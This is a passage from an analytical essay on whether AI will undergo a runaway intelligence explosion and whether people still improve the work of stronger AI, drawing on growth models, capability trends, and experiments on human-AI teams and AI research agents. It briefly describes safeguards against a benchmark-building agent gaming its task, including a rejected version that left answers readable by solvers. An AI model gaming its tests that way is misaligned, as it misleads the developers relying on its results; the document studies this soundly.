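A company could test whether its reviewers still matter by letting a random selection of AI-written changes skip human review, then comparing how often reviewed and unreviewed changes cause serious failures over the next few years. If unreviewed changes still failed more often with each new generation of models, people would still be contributing, but if the difference disappeared, the partnership in that job would have been temporary. The fall in human review that He and colleagues recorded does not show whether reviewers still matter, because a company under pressure may drop useful checks as well as useless ones.

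Wages would be further evidence. If pay for a type of work followed the price of the computing power that could replace the workers, they would have reached the ceiling. If pay kept rising while equally capable AI became cheaper, customers or the law must be keeping people in the job. Labour's share of national income is a broader measure. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much popular culture people still create.

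Rules and preferences that keep humans involved would have to last even when people were tempted to drop them. If a country kept a law requiring human approval after its main competitor had abandoned a similar one, that would be much better evidence of a lasting arrangement than a law that had never put the country at a disadvantage. It would also be much better evidence if patients returned to a human doctor after trying a cheaper and better AI one.

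It would also matter whether people could take the work back. A hospital could test this by switching off its diagnostic AI for a week each year. If its doctors were slower but competent, the hospital could still stop using the AI. If it had to cancel the test because nobody could read the scans, the doctors would already have dropped out of the partnership, even if diagnosis was still officially their job.

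## The case against expecting a singularity

Kurzweil hopes that people will share in an explosion of intelligence, and Altman wants them to merge with AI before it overpowers them. Both expect machine intelligence to far surpass that of today's people. If it grows much more slowly than they expect, people who merge with AI will not gain a millionfold in intelligence, and everyone else will have less reason to fear losing their part in the work. Many sceptics accept that AI may one day outdo people at almost everything, but doubt that it will then improve itself at a runaway pace.

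### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke that case into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

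1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers is cautious about dates, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also adds to each premise the condition that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. A nuclear war could prevent this, as could a decision by people or the machines not to build anything more intelligent.

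He supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on engineers using a method they can keep improving. Parents already create human-level intelligence but cannot keep improving the process to get ever more intelligent children, whereas engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

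Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which contains Good's loop. The premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain, but if the gains halve with each generation, intelligence soon levels off.

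Enhanced people could take part in such an explosion. Chalmers counts a brain with powerful enough implants as AI+, and a person with such a brain might find ways to enhance it further. But he suspects that living tissue would limit the brain's speed. Enhancement would then be at best a first stage, and later systems would not use a biological brain.

### When growth explodes and when it slows

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about:

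dA/dt = cA^p

A is the ability of AI, t is time, and c is a constant that sets the initial speed. The exponent p sets how strongly progress depends on current ability. If p = 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1, and ability becomes infinite at a finite date if p is above 1. For example, if p = 2 and both c and the starting ability equal 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

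In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) contrasts that function with 2^t, which grows exponentially but is finite at every date. Many people who predict a "singularity" predict only exponential growth, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The effect of p is easiest to see in doubling times. Once A has doubled, the next doubling has twice as far to go, but progress is 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 0.8 of the time before. The total for infinitely many doublings is

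1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years

Physical limits would stop the process before then, but perhaps at a very high level. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, growth keeps slowing but never stops.

| Time for each doubling | p | 3 doublings | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 of the one before | 1.32 | 2.4 years | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
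| Same as the one before | 1 | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 times the one before | 0.74 | 3.6 years | 26 years | 187 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After three doublings, the fastest is little more than a year ahead of the slowest, and errors in measuring ability could easily hide the difference.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Computer chips are much faster than brain cells, but Walsh argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence. He adapts Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast, adding that it would still be unlikely to play chess. The comparison is less convincing for human researchers, because they have already made AI better. An AI that matched them and worked a thousand times faster could make rapid progress, except where it had to wait for experiments. Chalmers likewise thinks that a limited gain in intelligence combined with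 a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Walsh puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at improving. Learning to recognise speech doesn't teach a program to design learning algorithms. Likewise, people can pick up a new skill fairly easily but are slow to get better at learning in general, and scores on intelligence tests rose only gradually over the last century.

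People cannot copy or edit their brains, however, whereas developers can make a thousand versions of a program, test them all and keep the best. Designing learning algorithms is also a task that an AI can practise. Walsh's distinction explains why a better speech recogniser does not start an intelligence explosion, but it is a weaker objection when an AI writes and tests machine-learning code.

He also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold beyond which growth suddenly speeds up. Copernicus and Darwin both showed that people are less special than they had believed. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a sudden change when AI matches an average person. But the loop requires only that AI become good at AI research, which could happen gradually, before AI matches people at everything else.

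Finally, some problems get harder faster than computers improve. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million. Walsh adds that ordinary computers, however much they improve, will never solve problems proved undecidable. But these limits apply to people too. Chess programs beat every human player by finding good moves, even though they cannot calculate the game to its end.

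### Harder ideas and slower steps

Thorstad thinks believers in a singularity carry the burden of proof because the growth they predict is so unusual. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level about ten months later, and becomes infinite after a year and a half. Growth of this kind rarely lasts. In a famous 1960 model, world population would become infinite by 2026 if it continued on its course, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

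Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

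Thorstad expects growth to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, but semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, so companies had to spend far more on it. He argues that having AI do the research would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

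He is probably right that later improvements will be harder, but this does not settle whether p is above or below 1. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes three times as much research as the last. If each doubling also lets AI do 3.75 times as much research a year, the next doubling takes 0.8 times as long (3 ÷ 3.75). If AI can do only 2.5 times as much, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long. Chip companies had to find their extra researchers elsewhere, whereas an AI that improved AI could supply them itself.

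This reply assumes that running more copies of an AI gets more research done. A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), which defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that a laboratory that hires more people has to accept less and less talented ones, whereas copies of an imaginary researcher called Ava would all be as good as she is and could retrain in different fields. The reader accepted that a few Avas would help but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". Both effects are plausible, but neither Kirk-Giannini nor the reader had measurements that could show which was larger.

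Bottlenecks could also slow the loop, just as an hour of human checking limits how fast an AI can finish a report. In AI research, the bottleneck could be experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. A million AI researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, though they might learn to get the same information from fewer or smaller ones. An attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing in this way was inconclusive.

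Of Thorstad's objections, physical limits are the most certain to apply but the least useful for predicting people's future. The smallest transistors are about ten atoms wide, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must end somewhere, but as with the S-curve objection to Kurzweil, the limit might be far above human intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had produced brains close to that limit.

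### If intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that can grow. One person may be good at geometry and bad at judging character, and it is not obvious how to combine these abilities into one score, let alone compare that score with an AI's. Evans and colleagues' account of intelligence as a society of many minds raises a similar doubt.

Chalmers accepts that the objection may be right and restates his argument without the word. The argument now requires two abilities. The first, G, helps its owner create systems with even more of G, as programming might. The second, H, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and it increases when G increases enough. If both exist and nothing interferes, G will explode and H will rise with it.

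This version avoids the objection but predicts less. AI might become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming comparably wiser or better at making peace. Chalmers answers that a superb designer could build other systems with the missing abilities. That seems reasonable for abilities a designer can test quickly, such as writing a program that runs, but it might take decades to find out whether a peace settlement was wise.

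A related problem is that progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, but these ratings are already logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

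### What the trends show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, shows one acceleration followed by roughly steady growth. "AI capabilities progress has sped up", an undated Epoch AI analysis, found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. "GPT-6 Astra" (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model, a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5.

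METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, the best model's horizon had reached at least 16 hours, and "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) warned that METR's existing tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. Without new tasks, the measure that has shown the clearest acceleration cannot reliably show whether it is continuing, at the point where that evidence would be most informative.

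Even a reliable acceleration would not prove that AI was driving its own progress, because developers have also been adding resources. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on computing, and better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can do. Together these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If spending stopped growing, the increase would be 4.5-fold. A singularity requires growth that could keep accelerating without ever-larger outside investment.

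Economists have looked for signs of explosive growth in the wider economy, which Thorstad treats as a separate and more modest hypothesis. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether computing was replacing other inputs quickly enough to make economic growth take off, and concluded that the singularity was not near. His paper predates ChatGPT, but AI's economic effects since then have been modest too. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

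### Is AI research feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the feedback directly. They call growth self-sustaining if it would accelerate even without more people or chips, which happens when p is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, past discoveries alone give a p well below 1. AI adds another loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

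In a simplified version of their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three responses is greater than 1:

(algorithms to research) × (research to AI capability) × (AI capability to algorithms) > 1

Each response is the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 percent. They estimate the first response at about 1, since research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale derived from Epoch's index, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

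Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining progress would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. The researchers conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

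The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If they improve by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of three, the same formula gives a threshold of about 18 percent. If they improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough.

An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 of the 16 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but the last four would have added about 19 percent each, well above the threshold. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the laboratories has the real data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

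Even self-sustaining growth might last only a while. If a training run splits its computing equally between two steps, and AI removes almost all the computing needed for one, the run still needs about half as much as before, and improving that step further barely helps. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Some new algorithms also work well only in very large training runs, so they help little until someone builds more data centres.

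An explosion could also stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly in programming and mathematics while medicine, law and management changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an explosion in all abilities. It would match the economic data so far and leave people with plenty to do. But a narrow system might discover a better way to learn, which could then be applied to everything else.

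### The singularity as a story

Other critics focus less on growth rates than on how people talk about the future. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He borrows the image of a door that an invention opens, leaving people to decide whether to walk through. Altman's belief that scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them is a strong form of determinism. Chalmers is much less deterministic, since he thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will choose not to cause one.

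Expectations can also affect what happens. If enough customers believe that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, AI companies fund much of their spending with money from investors who expect great advances, and that spending makes the advances more likely. Fear makes them less likely. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, and it could happen even if the technological one never came. His definition is loose, so it would be hard to say when ordinary political conflict had turned into such a break.

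A more hostile criticism is that the singularity is a religion for people who don't believe in God. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil to Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. In both, believers look forward to a day when the old world ends and they receive new bodies that never die. Kurzweil also predicts the year this will happen.

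This may help explain why the idea appeals to people, but it does not make the idea false. Suppose a preacher who announces the end of the world every spring now warns his neighbours that the river is about to flood. They have good reason to distrust him, but his motives do not affect how high the river rises, and they can go and look. Likewise, the value of p does not depend on whether Kurzweil longs for immortality.

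Suspicion is still useful for deciding whose word to trust. For example, employees of a company that sells the AI reported the fourfold gain in productivity, so an outside measurement would be more reliable. The same caution applies to sceptics, since a translator or a professor may have strong personal reasons to hope that AI will soon stop improving.

### Doubts that AI has overtaken

In 2016 Walsh wrote that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance in it had come from human intelligence. That is out of date. *From AGI to ASI* notes that AI has evolved faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time.

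Walsh also quoted Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who had warned in 2011 that a "complexity brake" would slow progress in understanding the mind because each step required more specialised knowledge. He may have been right about the science of the mind, but developers largely avoided the problem by training systems on data without first understanding how people think.

Thorstad challenged believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that was growing exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate, although it covers mostly software tasks. Older philosophical arguments have also lost much of their practical force. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do. AI has still solved research-level mathematics problems, whatever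 the theorem implies about the mind.

Although he defended the singularity, Chalmers also misjudged the pace. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. The objections that ideas get harder to find, experiments are slow and computing is limited have held up better, because AI could match people at research and still be slowed by all three.

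### If AI improves without exploding

Growth that keeps slowing can still be fast at the start. In the slowest case in the table, a thousandfold gain takes 26 years if the first doubling takes a year, but only 26 months if it takes a month. Governments and employers would then have little time to adapt, even though p was below 1. *Rebooting the singularity* makes a related distinction between weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to affect safety.

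Slow progress in AI would not guarantee people a place either. In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years without an intelligence explosion, and thought people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Employers would have the same reasons to replace workers with AI whether it took four years to build or forty. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires AI that can do most jobs cheaply, however long it takes to arrive.

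Slower growth makes Kurzweil's millionfold gain by 2045 much less likely and Altman's argument for merging less urgent, but it also gives the developers of brain interfaces time to catch up. If each generation of implants takes eight years to design and test, a five-year explosion would end before the first generation was ready. In 26 years, developers could complete three generations, and people would have a better chance of merging with AI before it far surpassed them.

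## Does a person improve the work of a stronger AI?

If AI improves slowly, people may work for decades beside systems that outdo them at many tasks but still make mistakes. A person who is worse than the AI overall can still be useful, but only if she is right about some of the things it gets wrong and the team knows when to listen to her.

### Why a weaker partner can help

Suppose an AI and an engineer each estimate the cost of a bridge. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the AI's typical error is $1 million and the engineer's is $3 million. Statisticians work with the variance, the average squared error, which is 1 for the AI and 9 for the engineer. If their errors are independent, a mix that gives the engineer's estimate a weight of w has a variance of

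(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 9 = 1 − 2w + 10w²

| Engineer's weight | Variance of the mix |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 100% (engineer alone) | 9 |

The combined estimate is most accurate when the engineer's estimate gets 10 percent of the weight. Her errors are typically three times as large as the AI's, but including her estimate helps because her errors sometimes cancel the AI's. Giving her more than 20 percent makes the combined estimate less accurate than the AI's own, and weighting the two equally makes it far worse.

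As the AI improves, she adds less. If its variance falls to 0.1, her best weight is about 1 percent, and she reduces the variance by about 1 percent. If their errors are independent, her contribution never reaches zero, but it may soon be worth less than an hour of her time.

Errors are often not independent. If the engineer and the AI both rely on the same outdated steel prices, their estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Her estimate stops helping once the correlation between their errors reaches one third, the ratio of the AI's typical error to hers. With the improved AI, that threshold falls to about 0.1. Above the threshold, a statistician could still improve the AI's estimate by adjusting it away from hers, though few people would consider that a partnership between her and the AI.

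An employer could instead ask a second AI. Averaging two AIs that are each as good as the first gives a variance of (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between their errors. This is lower than the engineer's 0.9 when r is below 0.8. Two copies of one model might well have a higher correlation than that, and AI reviewers of scientific papers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. The engineer's main advantage may be that she makes different mistakes from the AIs.

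### When nobody knows whom to trust

The figure of 10 percent depends on knowing how accurate each estimate is and how the errors are related. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out what a team can guarantee without that knowledge. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has a disease. It assumes that the person and the AI are both calibrated, so when either gives a group of patients a 90 percent chance of illness, 90 percent of them are ill. The team then uses a fixed rule to turn the two probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them or following whichever party is more confident.

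A team that is never less accurate than its worse member meets a very low standard. The theorem shows that only rules that practically always follow the same member can guarantee even this standard.

An invented clinic with 200 patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
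| 90 | 40% | 40% | 40 |

An AI and a doctor each estimate the chance that each of 200 patients is ill, and both are calibrated. The AI gives 100 patients a 90 percent chance, and 90 of them are ill. It gives the other 100 a 40 percent chance, and 40 of them are ill. The doctor's estimates have the same pattern, but the two disagree about 20 patients, all of them healthy. If each calls a patient ill whenever the chance is above half, each is right about 150 patients, or 75 percent. If they average their estimates or follow the more confident one, they call all the disputed patients ill and are right about only 140, or 70 percent.

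Each party's overall accuracy is known, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. Records could show this. If this clinic reviewed its disputed cases and started calling such patients healthy, the team would be right about 80 percent of the time. In a clinic where most disputed patients were ill, the same rule would do harm.

The theorem allows one exception, when a calibrated party is completely certain and the other can safely defer to it. On this basis, Peng and his co-authors suggest a division of labour in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Someone who saw a robot fitting a Buick bumper to a Cadillac could correct the mistake without knowing much about robots. But a probability of 95 percent isn't enough for the guarantee, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

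Real teams can exchange reasons as well as probabilities, an advantage the theorem leaves out. A doctor who mentions that the patient has just returned from the tropics may change the AI's estimate. The theorem also shows only that a rule can fail somewhere, not how often teams fail in practice.

### What happened to chess centaurs

Chess players have partnered with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess, in which each player consulted a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation, though six games are too few to prove it.

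In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included several grandmasters with computers and Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov attributed their victory to their skill in directing the programs and getting them to look deeper into a position. In the theorem's terms, they had learned which machine to trust in which kind of position.

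People remained useful for some years. Kevin Kelly reported in 2014 that centaurs had won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and engines playing alone had won 42, though these totals depend on how many of each took part. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned only from games against itself, beat the leading engine Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. By the early 2020s, nearly all games between top correspondence players, who may consult engines for days over each move, ended in draws.

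Those draws suggest that engines now play so well that even a good human idea rarely changes the result. They don't prove that the human players contribute nothing, because both sides have a person. People were apparently still adding something 17 years after a machine first beat the best human player in a match. In other fields, people might remain useful for longer, because the rules are less clear, or for less time, because AI now improves faster than chess engines did.

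### What experiments on teams have found

Most tests of human-AI teams are much shorter. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper tested for synergy, which means that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the human-AI team scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

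| Type of case | Team compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All cases | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

The average human-AI team did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain in creative tasks was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant.

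For lasting collaboration, the most important contrast is between tasks where the person is stronger and tasks where the AI is. One research group tested this by using the same design on different tasks. People sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing, while the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69 percent, so they would have done better to copy every answer. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73 percent, people scored 81, and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

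In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. That is risky when the person is the weaker partner. In the bridge example, it would be like letting the engineer choose how much weight her own judgment gets, when any weight above 20 percent does harm. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small average gain, but they produced only four results, so the gain could easily be chance. Comparing teams with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, is also slightly unfair to the teams, because luck will have inflated some of the higher scores.

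These experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the work with studies of generative systems. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and by 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure shrank to −0.20 when they left out experiments with unusual results.

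Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 percent, included a test of the AI by itself. Most researchers have tested whether AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. Teams did better when the person and the AI did separate parts of the work, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

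### Doctors and forecasters

In one medical trial, access to a stronger AI did little to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases and gave a random half of them access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median reasoning score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 evidently left most of its advantage unused, perhaps because they could not tell when it was right.

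Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) got a more hopeful result by taking the final decision away from the doctor. They used a computer to combine 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had already made with those of five language models, across 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models because, as in the bridge example, doctors and models tended to make different errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may leave fewer errors for doctors to correct.

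People can also save labour by checking only part of what the AI does. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, a language model sorted papers about cancer trials and people checked some of its choices, which cut the number of papers they had to label by about 80 percent. This made the people more productive, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI would have made without them.

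Forecasting allows a cleaner test, because the outcomes eventually become known. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people questions about future events. Those who could consult a strong language model were roughly a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no numerical forecasts. Like most of the literature, this shows AI helping people. A 2025 experiment by the investment firm Bridgewater came closer to showing how people might help a stronger AI, because it combined a weaker forecaster with a stronger one. Bridgewater's AI forecaster was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the markets alone. People could presumably improve a stronger AI's forecasts in the same way, as long as they knew or noticed things it missed and somebody gave their views the right weight.

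### Human direction in building a test

Choosing from a list is a small part of most jobs. Weston and Foerster's proposal for co-improvement concerns research, where people might add more by choosing the problem and changing the plan. Weston also co-wrote the AutoBenchmark study (Li and colleagues at Meta, October 2026), which varied how much direction an AI agent received while it built a benchmark, a set of test problems for other AI agents.

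The agent, a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1, had ten rounds to produce ten tasks. In each round it wrote the tasks, the grading rules and a sample solution. Muse Spark itself and a much smaller model then attempted the tasks. The agent read their answers and tried to make the next version harder. Low scores counted as success, because developers learn nothing about what to improve from a test that every model passes.

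An agent could cheat by writing impossible tasks, so its sample solution had to score at least 0.9 before any solver began. AI judges also rejected versions that were invalid, incorrect, infeasible or useless. One rejected version had the answers in files that the solvers could read.

One run had no human direction. In others, a researcher either wrote one sentence about what to test or wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. The group also had Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process, attempt the best version from each run:

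| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the agent's choice | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Brief | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | Brief | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 84.4 |

Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can identify when a scientist's reply really answers a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed.

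Part of the fall from 98.0 to 65.9 may have nothing to do with human guidance. The group ran the agent without direction only once, and the agent chose its own subject, which might have been easier. One sentence of direction made little difference to the other solvers' scores on Rebuttal Bench. Muse Spark's score fell from 90 to 84.4, while that of a model outside the process rose from 80 to 81.

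A fairer comparison is between brief and detailed direction on the same subject. Detailed direction lowered Claude's score by 17 points on Rebuttal Bench and by 6 on Graveyard Bench. With ten tasks, 17 points is worth less than two complete tasks. The detailed direction also came with curated sources, so the difference could have come from the researcher's ideas, her reading list or both.

A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, provides a better experiment. Models must repair faults that make AI training worse without producing an error message. After five rounds the agent was making little progress, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. The group then copied the run and let one copy continue alone. A person gave the other copy three instructions: set jobs that take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and check whether each repair changes the program's behaviour. With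 this advice, Muse Spark's best score ended at 64.2, and a model outside the process scored 48.8. Without it, the scores were 88.1 and 83.8.

Both copies had the same agent, subject, sources and history, so the advice is the most likely cause of the gap. But this was a single run, and a second AI might have given equally good advice. Muse Spark also judged the quality of its own benchmarks, and may have missed faults an outside expert would have caught.

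### AI researchers without human partners

Building a benchmark is one step in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. The projects used the central questions of two papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the paper the agent wrote.

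They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every technical fault themselves. They began with ideas much like those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

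The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and over as many as fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, though they needed to start again. A human partner who said on the second day that the whole approach was failing might have saved the project.

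Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether such advice would have worked. They studied two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers to the questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so it is less likely that one model's quirks caused the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

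The group had also asked twelve of its members for predictions. Nearly all who answered expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix. This mostly did not happen, which shows that even specialists can be wrong about which part of the work still needs a person.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude is at least a close collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

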